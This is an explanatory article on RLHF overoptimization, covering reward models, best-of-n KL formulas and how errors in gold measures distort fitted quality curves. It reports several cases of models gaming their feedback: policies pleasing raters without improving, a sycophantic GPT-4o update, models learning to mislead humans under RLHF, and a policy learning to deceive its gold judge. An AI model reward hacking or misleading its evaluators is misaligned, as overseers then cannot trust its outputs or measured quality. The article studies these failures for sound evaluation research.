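# Measuring true quality when human approval is what gets optimized

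## Approval, quality and the curve that relates them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for tasks that no formula can score, such as writing summaries or giving advice, but where a person can compare two results and pick the better one. The method treats approval as a sign of quality. However, raters work under time limits and miss errors, so a model trained hard for their approval may learn to please them, and get higher ratings, without getting better at the task.

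Telling the two cases apart requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from those ratings. Here, the *policy* is the AI model whose outputs people judge and developers optimize. *Approval* is the rate at which ordinary raters, under normal time limits, judge an output correct or good. *True quality* is the property those raters are trying to judge, such as whether an answer is actually correct. A *gold measure* is the procedure an experiment uses to stand for true quality, and it can be wrong.

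### Training on human ratings

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed the usual three-step procedure to train models that summarize Reddit posts. First, paid labelers read a post with two candidate summaries and chose the better one, producing 64,832 comparisons. Second, the researchers trained a *reward model* to predict the labelers' choices. It gives each summary a single score, and the difference between two summaries' scores represents the log odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. Third, they adjusted the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of text more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

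The reward model was needed because each main training run went through a million summaries, far more than people could rate. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the reward model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

A reward model predicts its labelers' preferences imperfectly. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training against that reward model therefore favors longer summaries than the labelers wanted.

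### Best-of-n selection and KL divergence

A simpler way to optimize against a score is *best-of-n* selection, in which the policy produces n outputs for the same prompt and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, and a larger n means stronger optimization.

Researchers compare amounts of optimization by measuring how far the optimized policy has moved from the starting one. The standard measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For an optimized policy π and a starting policy π₀, it is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that π produces, measured in nats. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the optimized policy's typical outputs are all ten times as likely as they were under the starting policy, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

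For best-of-n the divergence has a short formula. Place every possible output on a scale u from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest), so that a single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which means that an output at position u has become n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The average of the logarithm is log n + (n−1)·E[log u]. For the winning output E[log u] equals −1/n, and so

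KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this common formula is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the n outputs almost always differ and their scores do not tie.

KL grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy, so researchers usually plot its square root. This *optimization distance*, d = √KL, grows very slowly with n:

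| n | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

### The overoptimization curve

The *overoptimization curve* plots true quality against d. It typically rises and then flattens or falls. Measuring it takes many labels because the differences between neighboring points are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold measure and treating its scores as the truth by definition. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these labels to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The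 proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a while and then fell.

Two formulas fitted the gold score, one for each method of optimization. With R as the gain over the starting policy,

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α sets how steeply quality rises at first and β sets how quickly the gains erode. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At d = α/β quality is back at its starting level, and beyond that the optimized policy is worse than the original. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues think the formula probably fails close to the origin. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

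The meaning of α and β is open to interpretation, but Gao and colleagues relate both to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, choosing the output with the highest proxy score partly favours outputs with high noise. In the simplest case, where the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed, the expected gold gain is only a fraction Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) of the proxy gain. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real on average. Noise of this kind makes the curve less steep but cannot turn it downwards, and the researchers interpret the gap between α and the proxy's own slope as the size of this effect.

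A downturn in true quality needs another cause, and the paper attributes the downturn coefficient, β, mostly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger, which fits this explanation, but the experiments did not isolate the two mechanisms.

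A distance on the horizontal axis, such as d = 2, is meaningful only within one method of optimization. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score, and a policy can change in many ways that don't affect quality.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their setup is that it includes the mismatch between a reward model and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. Labelers may choose an option that only appears to match their intent. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. This cannot happen in the synthetic setup, because the gold model replaces the human labelers and its scores are correct by definition.

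Coste, Anwar and colleagues later repeated the setup in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using openly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, they flipped a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. Combining several reward models conservatively, for instance by taking their lowest score, practically removed overoptimization under best-of-n. Random flips average out over many labels, but human raters often make systematic mistakes, such as favoring confident or long answers, and five reward models trained on the same biased labels can all learn that bias.

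The most recent version of the curve concerns the amount of data. Gao and colleagues had found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance, but they found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows as

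√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, so that √K is the optimization distance d. The reasoning treats optimization as picking the best of many draws from a normal distribution on the strength of imperfect information. The budget K limits how selective the policy can be, and log M limits how well the data can tell good outputs from better ones. While K is the smaller of the two, the gain rises in proportion to d, which matches the early part of the earlier curves. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings nothing. A developer should therefore raise the KL budget only with the logarithm of the data.

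To test the data half of this rule, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score under best-of-n at each value. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted that proxy slightly better than √log M. The results are strong evidence for very slow growth but weaker evidence for the square root. The rule describes only the height of the peak, not the decline after it. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

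In this experiment, as in the earlier ones, more comparisons bring the proxy closer to the truth because the gold model provides the labels. If human raters shared a systematic error, more comparisons would teach the reward model that error more precisely.

### From quality axis to optimization target

Earlier plots of this kind put human preference on the vertical axis, as the standard for judging the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with increasing amounts of optimization against an early reward model, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Preference for the policies' summaries rose under light optimization and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred.

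For short summaries of short posts, that was a reasonable choice. The researchers defined quality by their own judgment, hired labelers because they could not do all the comparisons themselves, and checked how often the labelers agreed with them. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one set of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. They checked because the model in an earlier project had produced summaries that labelers rated highly but the researchers considered fairly poor.

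The same problem has since appeared in a widely used product. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on RLHF recounts how OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model endorsed almost anything users told it. Training had included a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users, people preferred the new version, though some expert testers said it felt off. Approval was part of the training target and was then used to check the result, so the check had the same weakness as the target.

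When training optimizes approval, approval is one of the things being tested, so the vertical axis needs a different measure. Using more raters of the same kind does not solve this. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) studied collections of texts that several people had rated. In part of the work, they selected texts by one person's ratings and used the average of the other raters' scores as the gold score. For gentle optimization, the gain follows Ad + Bd², where d is the optimization distance. This is the same shape as the best-of-n parabola, with B in place of −β. A reflects how closely the selecting score tracks the gold score, and B reflects how quality changes as selection concentrates on the highest-scoring items. With A and B estimated on 30% of the items, the formula predicted the gains on the remaining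 70% better than simpler baselines did.

The method is useful for forecasting, but the tests stopped at a KL of 0.10, which is less than the KL from choosing the better of two outputs. More important here, Choi and colleagues use a held-out average of human ratings as the gold standard, so if every rater makes the same mistake, selecting for that mistake counts as a gain.

### Training reward, approval and true quality

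Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that earlier work often merged into two. The training reward is the score that the optimization process actually raises, usually the output of a reward model. Approval is what time-limited people say about the same outputs. True quality is what the developer wanted in the first place. An experiment that plots all three against d can give quite different diagnoses:

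| Training reward | Approval | True quality | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The policy is improving |
| Rises | Flat or falling | Flat or falling | Reward-model error: the score has come apart from what people approve |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falling | Rater error: people approve outputs that are no better |
| Rises | Flat | Rises | Raters do not recognize a real improvement |

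If researchers don't measure approval and find that reward rose but quality did not, they can't tell whether the reward model or the raters were at fault. If they don't measure true quality, they will mistake rater error for progress. If they don't measure the training reward, they can't tell whether flat approval means that the reward model was wrong or that the optimization was too weak to have any effect.

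Both errors often occur together, and their sizes can then be separated. If the reward is expressed as a predicted approval rate, the whole gap splits into two parts:

reward − quality = (reward − approval) + (approval − quality).

In an invented case, the reward model predicts 85% approval, people approve 70% of the outputs, and 50% are correct. The 35-point gap between predicted approval and correctness consists of 15 points of reward-model error and 20 points of rater error. More comparisons or a larger reward model can reduce the reward-model error but not the rater error. To make fewer errors, raters need more time, better tools or more expertise.

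The gap between approval and quality has to be measured at more than one value of d to see whether it widens, because raters already make mistakes about the starting policy. If approval exceeds quality by 20 points both before and after optimization, optimization has not made the raters' errors worse. One sign of widening is a rise in the *false approval rate*, the share of wrong outputs that ordinary raters approve. Wen and colleagues found such a rise in experiments where approval went up and correctness barely changed.

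### The cost of optimizing against people directly

Having people select outputs themselves, without a reward model, would eliminate reward-model error, and any remaining gap would come from the raters, but it is practical only for weak optimization. By the best-of-n formula, reaching d = 2 takes about 148 rated outputs per prompt, which is more than seven hours of work at three minutes per judgment. Reaching d = 3 takes about 22,000 outputs per prompt.

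Even 148 is optimistic, because it assumes that raters can rank the outputs finely. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a policy with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, for which the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The same reasoning applies when raters only answer yes or no, since their ratings don't distinguish between approved outputs. If they approve a share p of the starting policy's outputs, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/p). If they approve half, d cannot exceed 0.83. With yes-or-no ratings, the policy could reach d = 2 only if raters initially approved fewer than about 2% of its outputs.

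True quality may start to decline only with even more optimization. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 outputs per prompt to reach that point. Experimenters therefore optimize against a reward model and ask people to rate a sample of outputs at a few points during optimization, and the gold measure has to score the same sample.

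### Four gold measures

Researchers have four main ways to measure true quality, and errors in any of them alter the fitted α and β. The cheapest is to use tasks with checkable answers and check outputs against an answer key or a set of tests, neither of which the raters see. Where no key exists, a panel of experts can judge the outputs, with far more time than the ordinary raters had. In held-out adjudication, judges review a sample of outputs without knowing which policy produced each one, and researchers never use their verdicts for training or selection. A sandwiching experiment uses a task at which the model is better than the raters but worse than a group of experts, who then check the result.

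## How errors in the gold measure distort the fitted curve

A gold measure can accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones. If it makes these mistakes at steady rates, the overoptimization curve keeps its shape but looks flatter. If the rates change as optimization proceeds, the curve can peak in the wrong place or show no peak.

### The misclassification formula

Suppose that every output is either correct or wrong, and let q be the policy's true quality, the share of its outputs that are correct. The gold measure accepts a share s of the correct outputs. It also accepts a share f of the wrong ones, which is its *false pass rate*. The measured pass rate is then

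m = s·q + f·(1 − q) = f + (s − f)·q.

Suppose 50 of 100 outputs are correct, and the gold measure accepts correct outputs with probability s = 0.95 and wrong ones with probability f = 0.15. On average, it accepts 47.5 correct outputs and 7.5 wrong ones, so the pass rate is 55% when true quality is 50%.

Medical statisticians use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they call s the test's sensitivity and 1 − f its specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the correction based on this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and applies it to AI models that grade other models' outputs. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) uses the term "gold standard bias" for the error from treating an imperfect reference test as perfect, and notes that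 reference tests are almost always imperfect.

The gold measure's two kinds of mistake, passing bad outputs and failing good ones, partly cancel. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.15, the pass rate is too high when true quality is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%. At exactly 75% the pass rate is correct, even though the measure gets 7.5% of outputs wrong. A pass rate that matches true quality for one policy is therefore weak evidence that the measure is accurate.

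The formula also assumes that "correct" means what the developer cares about. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that read dental X-rays, separates three properties of a reference: its independence from the data under test, its accuracy, and whether it concerns the right thing. An expert's reading of an X-ray is a suitable reference for a system that looks for dark areas on X-rays, but a poor one for a system meant to detect the disease itself. The rates s and f describe only accuracy, so they do not capture this difference.

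### A worked example

Take a policy whose true quality follows the best-of-n parabola:

q = 0.50 + d(0.20 − 0.05d).

Quality rises from 50% to a peak of 70% at d = 2 and is back at 50% at d = 4. (These are round numbers for illustration. Under best-of-n, d = 4 would take about 24 million outputs per prompt.)

The table compares true quality with the pass rate under three gold measures. All three start with s = 0.95 and f = 0.15. One keeps both rates constant. In another, the false pass rate rises with optimization, f = 0.15 + 0.10d. In the third, the false pass rate stays constant, but the share of correct outputs that pass falls with optimization, s = 0.95 − 0.05d.

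| d | True quality | Pass rate, constant errors | Pass rate, rising f | Pass rate, falling s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.670 | 0.705 | 0.638 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.770 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.670 | 0.775 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.750 | 0.450 |

### Constant error rates

When s and f stay the same, subtracting the starting pass rate removes the leading f from the formula:

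measured gain = (s − f) × true gain.

In the example, s − f is 0.80, so the measured gain at the peak is 0.16 instead of 0.20. Both coefficients of the parabola shrink by the same factor, α from 0.20 to 0.16 and β from 0.05 to 0.04. The peak is at α/(2β), which depends only on their ratio, so it stays at d = 2. The peak of the reinforcement learning curve, at exp(α/β − 1), doesn't move either.

The factor s − f is called Youden's index. If it is zero, the measure accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often, so the curve is flat whatever the policy does. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checkers, reports that the index also scales the learning signal in training when an imperfect checker supplies the reward and its mistakes are random.

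Epidemiologists call this situation *non-differential misclassification*, meaning that the error rates are the same in the groups they compare. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) gives an example from a trial of sildenafil (Viagra). A questionnaire classified 48% of treated men and 14% of men on placebo as having normal function, a difference of 34 points. An earlier validation study had put the questionnaire's sensitivity at 0.97 and its specificity at 0.88, which gives an index of 0.85. Dividing the difference by this index gives about 40 points (the paper reports 41 because it subtracts rounded rates), so the uncorrected difference understated the drug's effect.

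Relative improvements, unlike differences, don't depend on s if the measure never accepts a wrong output. In that case m = s·q, so the ratio of two pass rates equals the ratio of the true qualities. Even a small false pass rate f lowers the measured ratio. Cappelleri and Chambers show that when the true response rates are 80% and 40%, a specificity of 95% (f = 5%) lowers the ratio from 2.0 to 1.88 even with perfect sensitivity. A claim that optimization "doubled" the share of correct answers is therefore especially sensitive to f.

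The assumption that error rates stay constant is often untested. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge model to estimate how often pairs of reviewers of the same scientific paper raised similar points. The judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on a calibration set, and the study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. The calibration set contained no pairs of two human reviewers, and the study describes applying the rates to such pairs as plausible but untested. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats the problem more formally by distinguishing the distribution of examples used for calibration from the distribution under test. Optimization changes the outputs, so an overoptimization curve has a different test distribution at every value of d, and error rates estimated on the starting policy may not hold for any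 later policy.

Borrowed error rates are easy to check, because if the rates are constant, the pass rate must lie between f and s, apart from sampling noise. In a second analysis of the sildenafil trial, Cappelleri and Chambers used a different definition of response, for which earlier work gave a sensitivity of 0.74. The observed response rate among treated men was 0.76, above that sensitivity, so the correction produced 116.5 responders out of 112 men. Such a result means the borrowed error rates do not fit the data.

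### A false pass rate that rises with optimization

The policy is never trained on the gold measure, but it can still learn to produce errors that the measure misses. Training rewards errors that ordinary raters miss. If the gold measure tends to miss the same kind of error (a *shared blind spot*), then as training continues, it will score a growing share of the policy's wrong outputs as correct.

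The effect on the curve follows from the slope of the measured pass rate. With s constant,

slope of m = (s − f) × slope of q + (1 − q) × slope of f.

At the true peak, the slope of q is zero but the last term is still positive, so the measured curve is still rising, in the example by 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 per unit of d. The true peak is at d = 2, and the measured peak is at about d = 2.6. At d = 4, true quality has returned to its starting level, but the pass rate is still 20 points above its starting value. This entire gain comes from wrong outputs that pass, which increase from 7.5 to 27.5 out of every 100 outputs. If f rose by 0.13 per unit of d instead of 0.10, the measured curve would rise over the whole range.

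High initial accuracy in the gold measure does little to protect the fitted curve from distortion. The measure in this example judges 90% of the starting policy's outputs correctly. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) makes the same point about AI-generated labels in social science, which can be more than 90% accurate and still badly bias a later analysis because their errors are not random.

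A rise in f can be harmless. Training may remove the obvious errors first, which leaves wrong outputs that are harder to detect on average, so f goes up even though the policy has learned nothing new about hiding mistakes. The share of all outputs that are wrong but still pass, f(1 − q), is what inflates the curve. With s constant, the measured gain equals s times the true gain plus the change in this share. If training fixes obvious errors and leaves the hidden ones alone, the share does not grow and the measure still understates the gain. Training inflates the curve when it replaces visible errors or correct answers with hidden errors.

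There is good evidence that false pass rates depend on which model wrote the outputs. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without seeing the answer key. One 72-billion-parameter model passed 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by a weak model and 83% of those written by a much stronger one. If half the outputs were wrong in both cases, that change alone would raise the overall pass rate by about 25 percentage points. The researchers attribute it to strong models tending to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, whereas weak models contradict themselves. Acceptance of correct answers changed much less.

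That experiment compared different models, not one policy at successive stages of optimization. Gupta and Joshi treat drift in error rates during training as a hypothesis for checkers that compare outputs with a trusted answer, but they report a case of it when a language model did the grading. During training against a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited items that did not deserve credit grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

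A policy can also learn to exploit the gold measure itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with a large language model as the "gold-standard" judge and smaller judges trained to imitate it. When the policy was trained against smaller judges that scored without reasoning first, its gold score eventually fell, as usual. When those judges reasoned before scoring, the gold score stayed high, but the researchers read the outputs and found that the policy had learned to deceive the gold judge as well. From the gold scores alone, having the smaller judges reason first would have seemed to solve the problem.

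Gao and colleagues' appendix contains an example of a gold measure making an error. They gave a policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and printed the answer chosen at increasing values of n. At n = 10 the answer was a sponge, which is correct, and the gold model scored it 0.48. At n = 30,000 the answer was a pothole, described as a weakness in a road surface, and the gold model scored it 0.55. Stronger selection led to a worse answer with a higher gold score in this case, though a single question proves little about averages.

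Medical researchers have studied the same problem as *differential misclassification*, where error rates differ between groups. According to *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, in realistic simulations an imperfect reference caused relatively little bias in the difference between two tests. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other test's were not. An optimized policy and its starting policy can differ in this way if training has selected for errors that the gold measure misses.

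### Correct outputs that the measure increasingly rejects

The acceptance rate s can also change. If the measure rejects more correct outputs as d grows, the slope of the measured curve gains a negative term, q × (slope of s), so the measured curve is already falling at the true peak. In the last column of the worked example, the measured peak is at about d = 1.5 instead of the true d = 2. At d = 4 the pass rate is 10 points below its starting value, although true quality is back where it started, so a researcher would wrongly report that optimization had reduced quality.

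Errors in the gold measure distort the fitted curve when a policy improves in ways that the measure scores inaccurately. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested programs that use fixed rules to compare a model's mathematical answer with a reference answer. The programs accepted almost no wrong answers, but they recognized only 86% of correct ones on average, and only 78% on one difficult dataset. They recognized a smaller share of the correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that strong models solve complicated problems that weaker models cannot, and the answers to those problems can take many equivalent forms.

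Judges without an answer key have a similar weakness. Zhou and colleagues found that these judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. Their own solutions are wrong more often on hard problems, which leads them to reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the judges in these experiments rejected 49% of the correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. A policy that learns to solve harder problems would therefore have more of its correct answers rejected.

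The direction of the bias depends on which group has the higher error rate, as in vaccine research. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports simulations in which the test never gave a false positive but detected infections at different rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. When the test detected 97.5% of infections in vaccinated people and 92.5% in unvaccinated people, the estimated odds ratio was 9% too high; when the rates were swapped, it was 4% too low. When detection was equally imperfect in both groups, the bias was at most 3%.

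The table below shows what a researcher would conclude from fitting the best-of-n formula to the worked example, using the gains at d = 1, 2, 3 and 4 with no sampling noise.

| Source of the gains | α | β | Estimated peak | Measured gain at d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.200 | 0.050 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Constant errors | 0.160 | 0.040 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Rising f | 0.172 | 0.031 | 2.8 | +0.20 |
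| Falling s | 0.116 | 0.035 | 1.6 | −0.10 |

With the rising false pass rate, the fitted β is about 40% too low. With the falling acceptance rate, β is also too low, but α shrinks even more, so overoptimization looks worse than it is. A fitted β is therefore hard to interpret alone. The ratio of α to β is more informative because it determines the peak.

Both rates may drift at once, and the two distortions can hide each other. If f rises and s falls at the speeds assumed above, the measured peak is at about d = 1.9, almost exactly where it should be, but the pass rate at d = 4 is 10 points above its starting value. A peak in a plausible place therefore does not show that the measure's error rates are constant.

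### Errors shared with the raters

Researchers also use a gold measure to estimate the raters' false approval rate. The usual method is to count how many outputs the raters approved among those the gold measure rejects. The estimate depends on whether the raters and the gold measure make the same mistakes.

Suppose again that half of 100 outputs are correct, with s = 0.95 and f = 0.15, and that raters approve 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. The gold measure rejects 42.5 wrong outputs and 2.5 correct ones. If its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, the raters approve 15 of these 45, which gives an estimated false approval rate of 33%, slightly above the true 30%. Suppose instead that the raters approve every wrong output that the gold measure accepts. They still approve 30% of all wrong outputs, but the gold measure accepts half of the ones they approve, so the estimate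 falls to 22%, well below the true rate.

*The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) gives the general formulas for when the test's errors are unrelated to the reference's. In that case, a useful test's measured sensitivity is unbiased only if the reference has perfect specificity. By the same algebra, the estimated false approval rate is unbiased only if the gold measure never rejects a correct output. A numerical example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* shows the effect of related errors. The reference test finds half of all cases and gives no false alarms, and the test under study has a true sensitivity of 80%. Its measured sensitivity is also 80% if the errors are unrelated, but 96% if they have a correlation of 0.4 among the sick patients.

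*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) found in simulations that an imperfect reference could inflate accuracy so much that a classifier no better than a coin toss scored fairly high on a standard index. Foody adds that researchers often don't check the quality of their reference, even though expert labelers have disagreed on up to 25% of cases in some medical research and about 30% in a study of satellite images.

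If training makes the flaws that both the raters and the gold measure miss more common, the measured false approval rate may stay flat or fall while the true rate rises. A flat measured rate is therefore weak evidence that optimization has left the raters' errors unchanged.

### Sampling noise

Each point on the curve is an estimate from a limited number of outputs. As Chen and colleagues note, the variance of a measured pass rate m is m(1 − m)/n, where n here is the number of outputs judged. For 250 outputs and the pass rates in the worked example, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. The difference in pass rate between two policies that answered separate sets of prompts has a standard error of about 4 points.

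This is enough to detect the initial rise, since under constant errors the pass rate increases by 16 points between d = 0 and d = 2, nearly four standard errors. The decline after the peak is much harder to detect, because the pass rate falls by only 4 points from d = 2 to d = 3, about one standard error. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need around 2,100 outputs from each policy.

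A perfect measure would need a sample of around 1,400, because the true fall is 5 points. Shrinking the gains by a factor of s − f multiplies the required sample size by roughly 1/(s − f)², which is about 1.6 when the factor is 0.80. Constant errors don't move the peak, but finding it takes a larger sample.

Two features of the design change these figures. Using the same prompts for every policy reduces the noise in the differences between them, since a hard prompt lowers all the pass rates together. But several outputs for one prompt contain less information than the same number spread over different prompts. The study of AI reviewers therefore resampled whole papers rather than individual pairs of comments when it calculated its margins of error.

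### Reusing ratings for selection and scoring

Another error arises when the same judgments both select the outputs and score them. If an experimenter generates several outputs per prompt, keeps one that the gold measure accepts, and reports the gold pass rate of the outputs kept, that rate will be 100% by construction. In the worked example at d = 0, the measure accepts 47.5 correct and 7.5 wrong outputs in every 100, so only 86% of accepted outputs are correct.

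Judging the selected outputs again removes most of the inflation. A second judge with the same error rates but independent mistakes accepts 84% of them, compared with the starting pass rate of 55%. That gain of 29 points is 80% of the true gain of 36 points. As in the simple case, the errors now shrink gains by a constant factor. If the second judge repeats the first one's mistakes, however, the pass rate remains too high.

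A milder form of the problem arises when a researcher measures five policies at different distances, picks the one with the highest pass rate and reports that rate as the height of the peak. If all five were equally good and each estimate had a standard error of 3 points, the reported rate would exceed the true rate by 3.5 points on average. The same overestimation occurs when developers use gold verdicts to decide when to stop training. One remedy is to split the judged outputs in two, using one half to choose the policy and the other to estimate its quality.

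Choi and colleagues' experiments avoided the problem because the rater whose scores guided selection never contributed to the gold score, so the same person's random errors could not affect both.

### How many points a fit needs

Fitting the best-of-n formula requires estimating its two parameters, α and β, and the starting pass rate. Measurements of the starting policy and two optimized ones therefore determine the curve exactly. The fit will look perfect whatever the data are, and the reinforcement learning formula will fit the same three points just as well.

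Such a fit is also very sensitive to noise. Under constant errors, the measured gains in the worked example are 0.12 at d = 1 and 0.16 at d = 2, which give the correct peak at d = 2. With 250 outputs per policy, the second gain has a standard error of about 0.04. If noise lowers that gain by 0.04, the estimated peak moves to d = 1.5. If noise raises it by 0.04, the peak moves to d = 3.5, and if noise raises it by 0.08, β is zero and the fitted curve never turns down.

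Four policies, counting the starting one, leave only one spare point for checking the formula. Five or six are a more reasonable minimum, but their range matters even more than their number, and at least some of them have to lie beyond the peak. With 250 outputs at each of d = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the standard error of β is about 0.008, small compared with a measured β of 0.04. If the same five policies are spread between d = 0 and d = 2, the standard error is about 0.032, and the curve can no longer be distinguished from a straight line. Halving the range therefore quadruples the standard error, and offsetting that takes 16 times as many outputs.

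Gao and colleagues used few parameters even though their gold scores were easy to obtain. They tried a version of their reinforcement learning formula with a finite slope at d = 0, but it extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law, which needed a third parameter, but its best fits were close to the logarithmic formula they already had. They tested their best-of-n formula beyond the original data. An experiment with human experts can do this on a smaller scale by leaving the most optimized policy out of the fit and predicting its pass rate.

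Choi and colleagues are cautious about inferring a decline from a fitted curve. In their formula, a negative B indicates that gains are beginning to level off near the starting policy, and they say it does not predict a collapse. They treat the sign of the curvature as secondary because it can easily flip when the curvature is close to zero.

A parabola can fit the measured gains well even when the gold measure is flawed. With the rising false pass rate, the measured curve isn't a parabola, but the fitted parabola misses the four gains by at most 1.4 points, less than half a standard error with 250 outputs. With 2,500 outputs, the largest miss would still be only about one and a half standard errors, and the same misfit could appear because true quality itself doesn't follow a parabola.

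### Real plateaus and failing gold measures

A curve can level off even while true quality falls, if the false pass rate rises fast enough to make up for the drop. It can also level off because true quality has stopped improving. Under the rule that Aouad and colleagues proposed in 2026, for example, gains stop once optimization has used up the information in the comparison data.

A researcher cannot distinguish the two histories from the pass rates alone. In the worked example with rising f, the pass rates are 55%, 70.5%, 77%, 77.5% and 75%. A researcher who assumes a constant f of 0.15 and calculates q = (m − f)/(s − f) will conclude that true quality rose from 50% to 78% and was still 75% at d = 4, when it had in fact returned to 50%. Because both histories produce the same pass rates, judging more outputs with the same measure would make the curve more precise but would not show which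 history is correct.

If the false pass rate f is uncertain, the estimate of true quality should be a range. At d = 4 the pass rate is 75%. A researcher who knows only that f is between 0.15 and 0.55 can say that true quality is between 50% and 75%, which covers everything from no improvement to a large one.

Comparing two gold measures can show that error rates are drifting, or changing with distance. If both measures have constant error rates, their gains are proportional at every distance. In the worked example, the gain under constant error rates is 77% of the gain under the rising false pass rate at d = 1, but 53% at d = 3 and zero at d = 4, so the error rates of at least one measure must be drifting. Proportional gains don't rule out drift, because the error rates of both measures can drift together.

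The error rates give more direct evidence. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. For a suspected plateau, the most useful outputs to examine are those the gold measure accepted from the most optimized policy. In the worked example at d = 4, about 5% of these would be wrong if the plateau were real, compared with 37% if the gold measure had failed. Reviewers who checked 50 of them more closely would find two or three errors in the first case and about 18 in the second, provided they could recognize the errors that the gold measure missed.

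## Experiments on tasks with checkable answers

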